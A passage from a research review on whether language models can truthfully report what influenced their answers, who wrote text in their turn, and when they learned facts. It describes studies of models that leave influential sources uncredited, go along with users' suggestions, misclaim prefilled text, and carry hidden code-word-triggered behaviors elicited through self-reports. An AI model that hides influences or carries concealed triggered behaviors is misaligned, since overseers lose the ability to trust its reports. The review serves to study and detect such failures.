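| Tag marking an answer as verified (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims to be an expert (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
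| Answer key in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search tools, other AIs and system prompts. In a separate check on tool outputs that had influenced its answers, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases. It had learned to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to tell how it would have answered without the information.

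Training on four kinds of source worked much better and also improved reports about verified-answer tags and self-described experts. When the researchers rephrased the prompts, the gain for tags fell from 0.24 to 0.04, partly because the untrained model did better with the new wording, and the gain for self-described experts fell from 0.11 to 0.08.

Notes in the system prompt still often went uncredited, even when the instruction mentioned system prompts. In one test, the note was presented only as the answer to the user's question. When the note was wrong, the trained Qwen3-8B followed it so consistently that it answered correctly just 1 percent of the time, but it credited the note in only 2 percent of the cases where the note influenced its answer.

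The results were better for longer texts. On science questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B without CREDIT training credited 98 percent of the influential passages and 65 percent of the others. Three versions trained with CREDIT credited 86 to 92 percent of the influential passages and 21 to 38 percent of the others, which raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. None of the training passages came from this question set, so the models had learned more than the wording of their training examples.

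Prompts with two conflicting sources were harder. Training on single-source prompts raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on two-source prompts from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, both Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases.

The models seem to have learned something about influence that carries over to new sources, along with habits specific to the sources used in training. A developer who trained a model this way would need to test it on every kind of source it might encounter, because a good score on one kind doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

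### Whether an outside model could do as well

A model's report of what influenced its answer may be accurate even if the model has no privileged access to its own processing. For example, someone who knows that a trivia question is difficult can guess that a small model needed the hint. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are accurate, not that they come from introspection, and one of their measurements supports this caution.

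In cases where the model had adopted the suggested answer, a classifier given only the question and the suggestion predicted influence with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's own report raised this to 0.87, so the report provided new information. But when the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, its AUC was 0.91 without the report, and adding the report raised it by only 0.03. An outside language model would often know whether a suggestion was correct, so it might be able to infer most of the information in the report.

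The cross-prediction test addresses this more directly by training a second model on the first model's behavior. Binder and colleagues did this for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user, which they tested with objections such as "Are you sure?" After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on the same Llama behavior, reached 76.5 percent. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50 percent of the time, so both models had learned something about when Llama gives in, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

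Llama had been much better than GPT-4o at predicting the first or second character of Llama's output. The contrast suggests that Llama's advantage doesn't extend to every question about its behavior. Whether a model gives in when a user objects may depend largely on things an outsider can judge, such as how difficult the question is or how firm the objection is.

#### A test with many kinds of edits

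In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a wider range of influences. They had an AI system look for unexpected behavior in a model's replies to real users' prompts, rather than planting a hint. The system then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code with a function called "randomNum(max, min)". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

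Each such edit gives a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether renaming the parameters would change its description of the range. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changes the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change is at most 15 points. The researchers leave out edits whose effects fall between these thresholds.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer these questions about themselves and, in separate runs, about each other. Each run used 23,944 examples, and both models trained on the same data about a given target, the model being asked about. On new questions, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one for both targets.

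Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and answered the same questions without training on either model's behavior. All four trained models matched its score or came close to it. Apparently, a capable reader with some general knowledge of how language models behave could work out most of what the trained models had learned by reading the conversation.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Opus tools that describe a model's activations in words or list the features active in them. With Gemma as the target, Opus's AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The activations may still contain useful information about what influenced the reply that the tools failed to bring out.

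The training carried over to users' suggestions, although its examples contained no planted hints. In one test, a user described a personal conflict, asked who was in the wrong and stated an opinion. The researchers used only cases in which the model's verdict agreed with the user's opinion, so agreement couldn't show whether the opinion had influenced the verdict. The trained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict in 82 percent of the cases where the verdict did change and 9 percent of those where it didn't. Before training, it predicted a change every time. The trained model did less well on exam questions with hints, where the corresponding figures were 83 and 53 percent.

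These were answers to a direct question about one piece of text, but a user is more likely to ask why the model answered as it did. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. After this training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where it had influenced the verdict, but also in 82 percent of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. The larger Qwen3.5-397B did better, citing 61 percent of the influential opinions and 31 percent of the others. A model that can learn to say whether a named influence mattered may still be unable to identify that influence without help.

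#### Evidence for privileged access

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, reached a different conclusion about Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added a hint with a random letter, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice exam questions, and selected the questions so that the hint changed Qwen's answer about half the time. They then fine-tuned both models to predict whether the hint changed Qwen's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

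| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct | Whether the answer changes (macro-F1, out of 100) | Content of the answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

The trained Qwen3-8B predicted whether a hint would change Qwen's answers much better than the trained Llama did. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the hint changed about half of its answers. The ability to report the hint's influence therefore came from the training, but Qwen gained more from the training than Llama did.

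The model making the predictions is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes, and fine-tuning can change its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested whether such a model's explanations match its current behavior or the original model's. At each training step, the researchers adjusted the training labels so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behavior. When at least about 70 percent of the labels agreed, the explanations matched the current behavior better than the original model's behavior. With less agreement, they matched neither well. This shows that a model's explanations can change along with its behavior. But the labels also changed with the model, so it may have learned about its new behavior from them rather than from access to itself.

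#### Why the results may differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no advantage where Li and colleagues did. The advantage may appear only with some models and tasks, which would also fit the sycophancy result for Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Or a broad task may need more training data, because a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any private information. It could learn this quickly with one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough when there are thousands of different edits.

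The two tasks also give an outsider different amounts of evidence. In Li and colleagues' task, the predictor sees the question and the hint but not Qwen's answer, which is a single letter. If Qwen can simulate its own answer, one forward pass might be enough to produce that letter, while Llama has to learn which letters Qwen tends to choose. In the other study, the predictor reads the whole reply before the question about the edit, so an outsider learns a lot about the target. The question is also about how often a behavior would occur over many replies, which a model can't simulate in one forward pass. Self-simulation would therefore help more with the hints than with the edits.

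The choice of test questions may also have hidden an advantage for self-trained models. Karvonen and colleagues removed edits whose effects seemed to have no clear explanation, and compared self-trained and cross-trained models only on the remaining 1,497 of 4,041 questions about Qwen3-8B. This makes sense for a test of explanations, but private information would be most useful for the unexplained effects. On the full set, the self-trained Qwen3-8B had an AUC 0.015 higher than Opus. However, Opus was not trained on Qwen's behavior, so this small lead may come from the training examples.

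The positive result also has a weakness, because the only outside model used to predict Qwen's answers was Llama, which differs from Qwen in many ways. Llama may be worse at the exam questions, and a predictor that knows the right answer is more likely to predict what Qwen would say without a misleading hint.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, giving each model the features themselves as input. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 77.0, statistically no different from Llama-3.1-8B. On that task, a model similar enough to the target could describe it as well as the target described itself. Comparing Qwen with a close relative on hints would show whether the same is true of reporting a hint's influence.

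Models can thus learn to report influence accurately, at least for short answers and familiar kinds of sources, but the evidence that they use privileged access is mixed. A stronger test would train two models on CREDIT labels from one of them, the target, and score only answers that agree with the suggestion. The test questions would be ones where the suggestion influences one model but not the other. A predictor that relied on how hard a question is for models in general would do poorly on these questions, while one with access to what the target would have said without the suggestion could still do well.

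## Reports of whether the model or someone else wrote a statement

Authorship, unlike a hint's influence, depends only on what happened in the conversation. Suppose a user writes that a meeting is on Tuesday, and twenty turns later we ask the model where that day came from. The correct answer is the user, even if the model would have guessed Tuesday on its own.

In most conversations, chat software labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and the model reads those labels along with the words. The model can therefore report correctly who wrote a statement by finding it and checking whose turn it is in, as can anyone else who has the transcript. The model may also have an internal record of authorship, much like the source trace for documents, if its activations or cache entries differ according to whether it chose the words or only read them. Only this internal record could give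 the model an advantage over an outside reader, so an experiment on privileged access has to distinguish reports that rely on it from reports that rely on the labels.

### The word-pair task

In the word-pair task of Ranjan and colleagues, a model copies the second word of some pairs from the user and generates the second word of others, so it can report the source correctly by checking whether the word was in the user's message. They tested six open models: the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. All are much less capable than the strongest current systems.

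In the first experiment, the researchers asked for the source right away, either in the same reply as the word or two turns later. All six models identified their own words 100 percent of the time, which Ranjan and colleagues attribute to the word still being in view. But a model that always replied "internal", the label for its own words, would also score 100 percent, and the user's words were in view too. Llama 3.3 70B identified the user's words correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. Gemma 3 12B did so only 48 percent of the time when the question came in a later turn, labeling about half of them "internal".

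Some source errors on supplied words began as copying errors. When Gemma 3 12B had to do the whole task in one reply, it failed to copy the supplied word in 63 percent of trials. If it made up a different word, "internal" is arguably the right report, but the scoring counted that answer as wrong. In the 53 trials where Gemma copied the word correctly, it always named the right source. Copying errors don't explain its failures when the source question came in a later turn, where it copied 129 of 144 words correctly but identified the source of only 53.5 percent of them.

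### Asking after a delay

In the second experiment, the model first completed 10 or 20 word pairs. The researchers then showed it the first word of each pair and asked whether the second word had come from the user or the model. Both steps took place in the same conversation, and the researchers ran 200 conversations for each model and condition. In half the conditions, they told the model after each response whether it was correct.

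| Condition | Accuracy on supplied words | Accuracy on the model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Models had identified their own words perfectly in the immediate test, but now they were less accurate on their own words than on the user's. Ranjan and colleagues see a parallel with human source monitoring, in which perceived events leave richer detail than imagined ones. But without feedback, most models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Their d′, which is 0 when a model is as likely to reply "internal" to the user's words as to its own, was close to 0. Their higher accuracy on the user's words therefore mainly reflects a tendency to reply "external". The lower-precision version of Gemma 3 27B gave that reply for every one of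 its own words in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback.

Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ without feedback of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. With a d′ of 2, a model with no preference for either reply would be right about 84 percent of the time. Llama 4 has more total parameters but did no better than the smaller models on several measures, so size alone doesn't explain Llama 3.3 70B's result.

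Average accuracy didn't improve when the model received feedback after each pair on which type of trial it had been, even though this put the source of every word in the transcript. The layout may have contributed, because the feedback on one pair arrived in the same message as the next pair. With feedback and 10 pairs, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means that it tended to swap the two labels. Its replies contained some information about who had supplied each word, but taking them at face value would have been less accurate than guessing.

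In the delayed test, the models' confidence didn't help to identify their errors. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between correct and incorrect reports. In the immediate test, they were more confident when they were right.

These results mainly show how badly a model can use a public record. An outside model that read the transcripts carefully could have answered every question, though Ranjan and colleagues did not test this. Llama 3.3's success is therefore no evidence of privileged access, and the other models' failures don't show that they lacked an internal record. Some failures may have occurred because part of the conversation was missing. The researchers left the maximum context length at the default of the software they used to run the models, and a conversation that exceeded it could have lost its earliest pairs.

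The task also shows why predicting a word is different from knowing who wrote it. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model given the same conversation up to the same point should write the same word again. Yet most of the models couldn't tell afterwards that they had written the word. They might have been able to predict their own words, although the experiment didn't test this. Even a perfect prediction would not show who wrote the word. Suppose the first word is "bed" and the model would follow it with "sleep". If the user wrote "sleep", the prediction would match the word in the conversation even though the model didn't write it.

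### Putting words in the model's mouth

A developer can write text, called a prefill, directly into the model's turn. The transcript then labels the text as the model's, so a model that relies on the label will wrongly report that it wrote the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to look for an internal record of what the model wrote. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and variants trained to refuse less often. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* announced the work in October 2025.

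The basic conversation has three steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks what word it brings to mind.
2. The experimenter writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models usually replied that it was an accident. They could have inferred this from the text, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock. Lindsey therefore ran the same conversation again and changed only the model's activations. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added this pattern to the activations at the sentence about the clock, before the prefilled reply.

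With the matching pattern injected, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind. Lindsey measured the effect on 50 pairs of sentences and words, using another Claude model to judge whether each reply disowned the word. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the other models showed a smaller effect. These comparisons use the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model, so they probably overstate the effect at settings chosen in advance.

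To test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the prefill, Lindsey added the pattern for a different word as a control. The matching pattern reduced denials more than this one did. Adding the matching pattern only after the prefill, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, didn't have a similar effect, so the pattern had to be present before the reply. He also checked whether the model could still repeat the original sentence, in case the injection had replaced what the model read.

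### Better evidence of access, but a false report

The prefill experiment is better evidence of internal access than the word-pair task because the text is the same with and without the injection. An outside model that read the two conversations would have no reason to judge them differently. Claude's replies did differ, so they must have depended on its activations.

The same experiment shows that this access can make a report false. The experimenter wrote "bread" in both conversations. The model correctly disowned the word without the injection but claimed it as its own with the injection. An outside reader who judged only by how odd the word was would have correctly concluded both times that the model had not written it. The cache transplants produced false reports in the same way.

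The question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" also leaves out the true answer, which is that someone else wrote the word. A model could reply "accident" because the word doesn't fit its earlier state, without representing that anyone had tampered with its turn. The experiment therefore tests whether the model treats a word as intended, which usually but not always matches whether the model wrote it.

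#### A stored intention or a late prediction

Lindsey thinks the model predicts its reply while reading the sentence, stores that prediction as an intention, and compares the word with it when the user asks about the word. He contrasts this with a model that ignores its earlier state and uses the sentence to work out again what it would have said.

The second process would be a form of self-prediction, and the experiment doesn't fully rule it out. The injection changes the activations at the sentence, and later computation uses them, so a model that predicted afterwards what it would have said might also arrive at "bread". Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

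Self-prediction may help a model recognize that someone else inserted a word if the model would never have chosen that word, but not if the model would have written the same word itself.

A later study of open models, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), found that models can report when someone has prefilled their response, using a mechanism that operates just before the judgment. This suggests that models check who wrote the text only when they need to, rather than labeling it as someone else's while reading and looking up the label later. It is still unclear whether the late check uses an earlier intention, and Claude may work differently.

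The same study found a second kind of recognition that doesn't involve a report. It measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Five open models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other four models' answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was true even when the researchers put its answers in the user's turn or removed the chat formatting, so the turn labels can't explain the lower entropy. The difference was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

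Part of the explanation seems to be that a model assigns higher probability to its own words than to others'. This resembles the advantage in self-prediction, since text that one model predicts well is less predictable to another. But G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports about prefills use a different mechanism. A model's output probabilities can therefore reflect whether it wrote a text, while its answer to a question about authorship depends on something else.

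### Longer passages

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about authorship more directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first found harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, that a model stated consistently across seven wordings of a question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it could reply "me" or "not me".

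Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never denied writing text it had written, for a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68 percent. Stronger prompting raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95 percent, so the basic question showed only part of its ability.

The researchers also recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference. When they inserted an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but said it had written the inserted turn in 28 percent of cases. In another 4 percent, it said it had not written the turn but kept to the inserted preference. Across all the models and types of insertion, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was close to zero, at 0.08.

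The 28 percent of cases are the most direct evidence here that a model can know what it would say and still misreport who wrote a statement. In these cases, the model's final answer showed which option it preferred, but it didn't conclude that someone else had written the earlier turn stating the opposite. It could in principle have treated that turn as its own and changed its mind, although the researchers had chosen preferences that stayed the same across rewordings.

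In longer tasks, the models' reports also depended on cues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix software problems. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages, and removing these tags substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own.

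In controlled comparisons, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model denied writing the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Explicit reports of authorship therefore seem to depend more on how a passage is written than on whether the model would have made the same choice. Another model that knew the first model's style could use the same evidence to judge authorship.

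## Reports of when and from what training data a fact was learned

A model can look back through the conversation to find out who wrote a statement, but not to find out where it learned that Paris is the capital of France. Pre-training changes the weights without recording which text led to which change. A model can learn a citation if the text contains one, but it learns the citation the same way it learns any other fact.

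*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) divides the methods for tracing a model's output into two groups. A developer can add markers to the data before training and look for them in the output, or someone can infer the source afterwards from the output, activations or weights. Inference works on existing models but gives only probable answers. A model reporting on its own ordinary training is in a similar position, because it has no markers to read and can't rerun that training without a given document.

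Early chatbots often invented references when people asked for them. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fabrication rates of up to 91.4 percent. Current models may do better, particularly when they can search the web, but a model that finds a reference by searching reads it from its context.

### A model with a known training history

Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B facts about 16,000 famous people in six groups, one group after another. Each person had a random alias, such as "sjdhf", and four question-answer pairs, such as "When was sjdhf born?" and "1st century BC". They trained the model on each group's data five times.

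Next, the researchers asked the model questions in a form it had not seen in this training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations before it answered. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a plane, where the six points lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. Four separate runs with different aliases gave nearly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the pre-trained model, since separate fine-tuning runs would probably not have created the same one.

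Probes distinguished the first group from the last with 90 percent accuracy but were less accurate on neighboring groups, especially the earliest ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe distinguished the first group from the last with about 85 percent accuracy.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether a model could report when it had learned about a person. They took a model that had learned about some people in one training stage and others in a second, and fine-tuned it on 80 percent of the aliases to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On the remaining aliases, the model named the right stage 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They leave open whether a model could do this without being trained on the question.

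### What the signal records

The researchers tested whether the probes were only detecting that the model was more confident about people it learned about recently. For each alias, they measured six properties of the activations, such as their overall size, and seven properties of the model's output scores, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. They selected aliases so that the two stages matched on either all six activation properties or all seven output properties, and trained new probes on the matched data. At eight of the last ten token positions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples.

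The researchers also matched the stages on how probable the model found the preceding tokens, which is closely related to the loss, the error that training reduces. This barely changed accuracy at most positions. Matching the stages on the confidence and variety of 20 continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left it well above chance, so confidence explains at most part of the signal. The researchers applied these controls only to the probes, so the model that learned to answer A or B may have relied on its confidence more than the probes did.

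Another test checked whether the signal reflects when a person first appeared in the model's training data or when they last did. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again. That group moved to the recent end of the line, so the signal doesn't record first exposure. Sometimes the groups that originally came after it moved too, and their order reversed. Training on one group's data 15 times instead of five also moved that group toward the recent end. Facts that a model learned long ago could therefore look recent if it was trained on them heavily.

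Recency doesn't fully explain the signal either. The researchers shuffled all six groups together and trained the model on the mixture 30 times, so that it had seen every group equally recently. New probes still distinguished the original first group from the last about 63 percent of the time, or about 60 percent when the aliases were made of ordinary words, such as "prickly cyan mouse". The researchers don't have a precise account of what the signal measures.

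The signal is also much weaker for individual training examples. In another version of the experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe then identified the stage containing a particular question only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely. The model seems to retain some information about when a name appeared in training, but much less about when a particular sentence did.

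### What an outside model would have to go on

The random aliases are relevant to privileged access because each was assigned to a stage by chance, so the stage can't be inferred from letters like "sjdhf". In a cross-prediction test, a second model would be trained on the same aliases and stage labels, then asked about new aliases. It could memorize the labels it had seen but would have to guess the others, so it should score about 50 percent where the first model scored 79.8. The difference would come from information in the first model's weights.

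Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't report a test with a second model, so this conclusion rests on the design of the experiment. They did run two similar checks. Probes trained on a model that had never been fine-tuned on the facts were 50 percent accurate, as were probes trained on a model that had learned about all the people in mixed order from the start. These checks help answer the objection that an outside model may fail only because it is too different from the target. Both models were closely related to the target, and the second had learned the same facts, but neither had gone through the two stages in order.

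The advantage depends on what the outsider can see. Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, the outside model has the first model's training data. If that data were sorted by training stage, anyone who had it could always answer correctly by looking up "sjdhf". The model has privileged access compared with an outsider who has only the question and the example labels, but not compared with one who also has the training records. Users of commercial models don't have those records, so the first comparison is usually the relevant one for them.

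Naming a training stage also identifies a source much less precisely than naming a document. In the two-stage experiment, each stage contained 32,000 questions and answers about 8,000 people, so a correct reply of "A" narrows the source down only to half of the data. A user who wants to know whether a medical claim came from a journal or a web forum would learn nothing from such a reply if the model read both kinds of text throughout its training. The ability might be more useful for telling whether a developer added a belief late, by fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

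### Reporting a learned behavior

Models can sometimes describe what training taught them to do without being able to describe the training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behavior but never described it. Lindsey gives the example of a model trained to make risky choices. When asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

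Lindsey argues that this requires privileged access. The model does seem to describe itself without having seen a description of its behavior, but someone who had read the training examples could also conclude that it would seek risk. In any case, the report concerns the model's current tendencies. A model can correctly call itself risk-seeking without being able to identify fine-tuning, or particular training examples, as the cause.

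The mechanism behind such self-descriptions may be simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of low-rank addition to a model's weights, was enough to produce them. Adding a single vector to the activations could reproduce the full behavioral effect. One fixed vector can probably hold little information about separate training examples, so the self-description more likely reflects the tendency the model acquired than how the model acquired it.

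*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this ability is unreliable without further training. However, fine-tuning sometimes makes reports worse. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to keep certain ingredients out of its recipes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, but the model's score for listing the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

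#### The behavior without its trigger

A behavior is easier to distinguish from its origin when the behavior has a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviors. One version replies in French whenever a rare code word appears in the prompt. In its fine-tuning data, 30 percent of the examples contained the code word and a French reply, and the rest were ordinary exchanges in English.

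To get a model to report its behavior, the researchers first compared its activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts. They then trained an adapter that keeps this difference active while the model answers general questions that don't mention a particular behavior or trigger, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" They asked each of 100 test questions five times and counted a success if at least one reply described the right behavior. The success rate averaged 66 percent across the seven behaviors and a control model with nothing hidden. But 29 percent of all replies described a distinctive behavior that the model didn't have.

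In the successful reports, the model describes the behavior, such as switching to French, but not the code word that triggers it. It often invents a different trigger, such as the user greeting it in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behavior, so these replies still counted as correct. Naming the trigger is the part of the report closest to answering a question about origin, and the model does worse at it than someone who read the fine-tuning data, who would notice the code word almost immediately.

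Even so, the reports don't merely repeat the training data. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each of five checkpoints, copies of the French-switching model saved during its fine-tuning. They measured how much more French each copy wrote with the code word than without it, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (a complete switch). At step 100 of 160 the score was 0.26, and through that step the model reported the behavior for at most 8 percent of the questions. From step 120 onward the score was at least 0.70, and the model reported the behavior for more than half of the questions. If the reports only repeated the data, they should have appeared earlier, because the model had already been training on the French examples for some time.

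Some reports also went beyond the examples. One model that had learned to answer trivia questions falsely began giving false answers to other questions too. An automated judge classified 420 of the model's 500 replies as correct descriptions of this general tendency, such as a statement that it tends to say untrue things. Independent raters agreed with only about 30 percent of a sample of such judgments across the behaviors, so the real number is probably much lower.

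According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), Shen and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviors to state what triggers those behaviors, and the models could do so even when the trigger was absent from the prompt. Models may therefore retain information about a trigger that they don't normally report. But a trigger is the condition that sets off a behavior, so a model that states it still hasn't identified the text that taught it the behavior.

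### Training that supplies the missing record

If a model doesn't learn the sources of facts from ordinary training, a developer can add citations to the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document combined facts from two to four biographies, and each fact appeared in only one document.

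The method has two stages:

1. The researchers give each document an identifier and train the model on the documents with the identifiers included. For example, a document that mentions Lora Johnston and three other people has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first letters of their last names.
2. They fine-tune the model to answer questions and cite the identifier. Asked where Lora Johnston works, it should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give the identifier of the document containing that fact.

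Only half of the documents appeared in the second stage. When the model correctly answered a question about the other half, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3 percent of the time. The model could have guessed part of an identifier from the last name in the question, so the researchers also tested random eight-digit numbers as identifiers. The model still cited the right document 39.8 percent of the time. In both cases, the model could output only identifiers that existed in the training data.

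The method worked only if the model learned to connect the identifier with individual facts. Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document gave poor results, perhaps because the model connected it with the document as a whole. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better, as did putting it at the end and having the model write out the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

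Training software usually packs several documents into one sequence to save time. When Khalifa and colleagues let the model read across the boundaries between documents, it associated identifiers with facts from neighboring documents, which severely hurt its citations. This failure shows that the model learns which identifier accompanies a fact. If a developer attached the wrong identifiers, the model would presumably learn those just as readily and cite them later.

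#### Real documents

Huang and colleagues tried the approach on Wikipedia pages, other web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on text with only the titles added, 2.4 percent of its citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. The figure rose to 32.6 percent when they also added artificial training text, including questions about what a named document says and answers that cite several documents. The added text was about seven times as long as the original documents combined.

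Another experiment tested how well the model could name a fictional document from different kinds of evidence. The table compares a model that saw the documents and titles many times with one that received the artificial questions and answers.

| What the model sees | Title added, repeated training | Trained to use titles |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 10.6% | 72.8% |
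| A question and the correct answer | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 6.0% | 54.2% |

The first model had memorized most of the titles but could barely use them to identify the sources of its answers. So besides storing titles in its weights, a model has to learn to recall the right one from a single reworded fact.

The second model did more than guess titles that sounded appropriate. Huang and colleagues ranked all titles by their similarity to each question and answer. Even among the hardest cases, where the correct title ranked 761st on average, 40 percent of citations were right, compared with 55.9 percent among the easiest. Guessing is a bigger problem with Wikipedia, where the title is often the name of the person or thing the question is about. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, had a citation precision of 23 percent on a set of Wikipedia questions. On the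 scientific papers, its answers scored 93 percent for correctness, but none of its citations were right. It was at a disadvantage because it could write any title, while the trained models could choose only from the real ones.

A correct citation in these tests doesn't always meet the history standard, which requires that the model learned the fact from the cited document. For the Wikipedia questions, Huang and colleagues checked whether the cited page supports the answer, but Qwen had probably learned many of those facts from other texts during its original pre-training. The fictional documents are better evidence because they were written after that pre-training and their facts were unlikely to appear elsewhere. In the main experiment, 24.4 percent of the citations to them were correct.

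This kind of training makes source reports more useful, but it doesn't give the model any special access to how it learned a fact. The model recalls a document's title much as it recalls a person's birthplace. Another model trained on the same documents and titles should be able to give the same citations, although neither study tested this.

### Learned phrases about training

A model with no record of where it learned a fact can still produce a sentence that sounds like a source report. The statement "I know this from my training data" may come from examples of how an assistant should talk about itself rather than from any check of the fact's source.

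Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced a similar phrase, "As an AI language model", through the public training data of small open models. The phrase never appeared in one large collection of pre-training text and appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in another. In the example dialogues used to turn the OLMo 2 base model into an assistant, it appeared roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn from the prompt, most of the trained self-descriptions disappeared.

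Šekrst studied statements about consciousness and didn't count phrases about where knowledge came from. The idea that those phrases arise in the same way is an inference, but developers write or select many examples of how an assistant should explain its limits, and such examples could easily mention training.

The phrase "from my training data" can be true without being informative. Almost everything a model outputs without a document in its context comes from training in some sense, so a model that always gave this answer would usually be right. The two-stage experiment with random aliases avoids this problem, because a model that gave the same answer for every alias would have been right only half the time.

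## Whether one ability underlies both kinds of report

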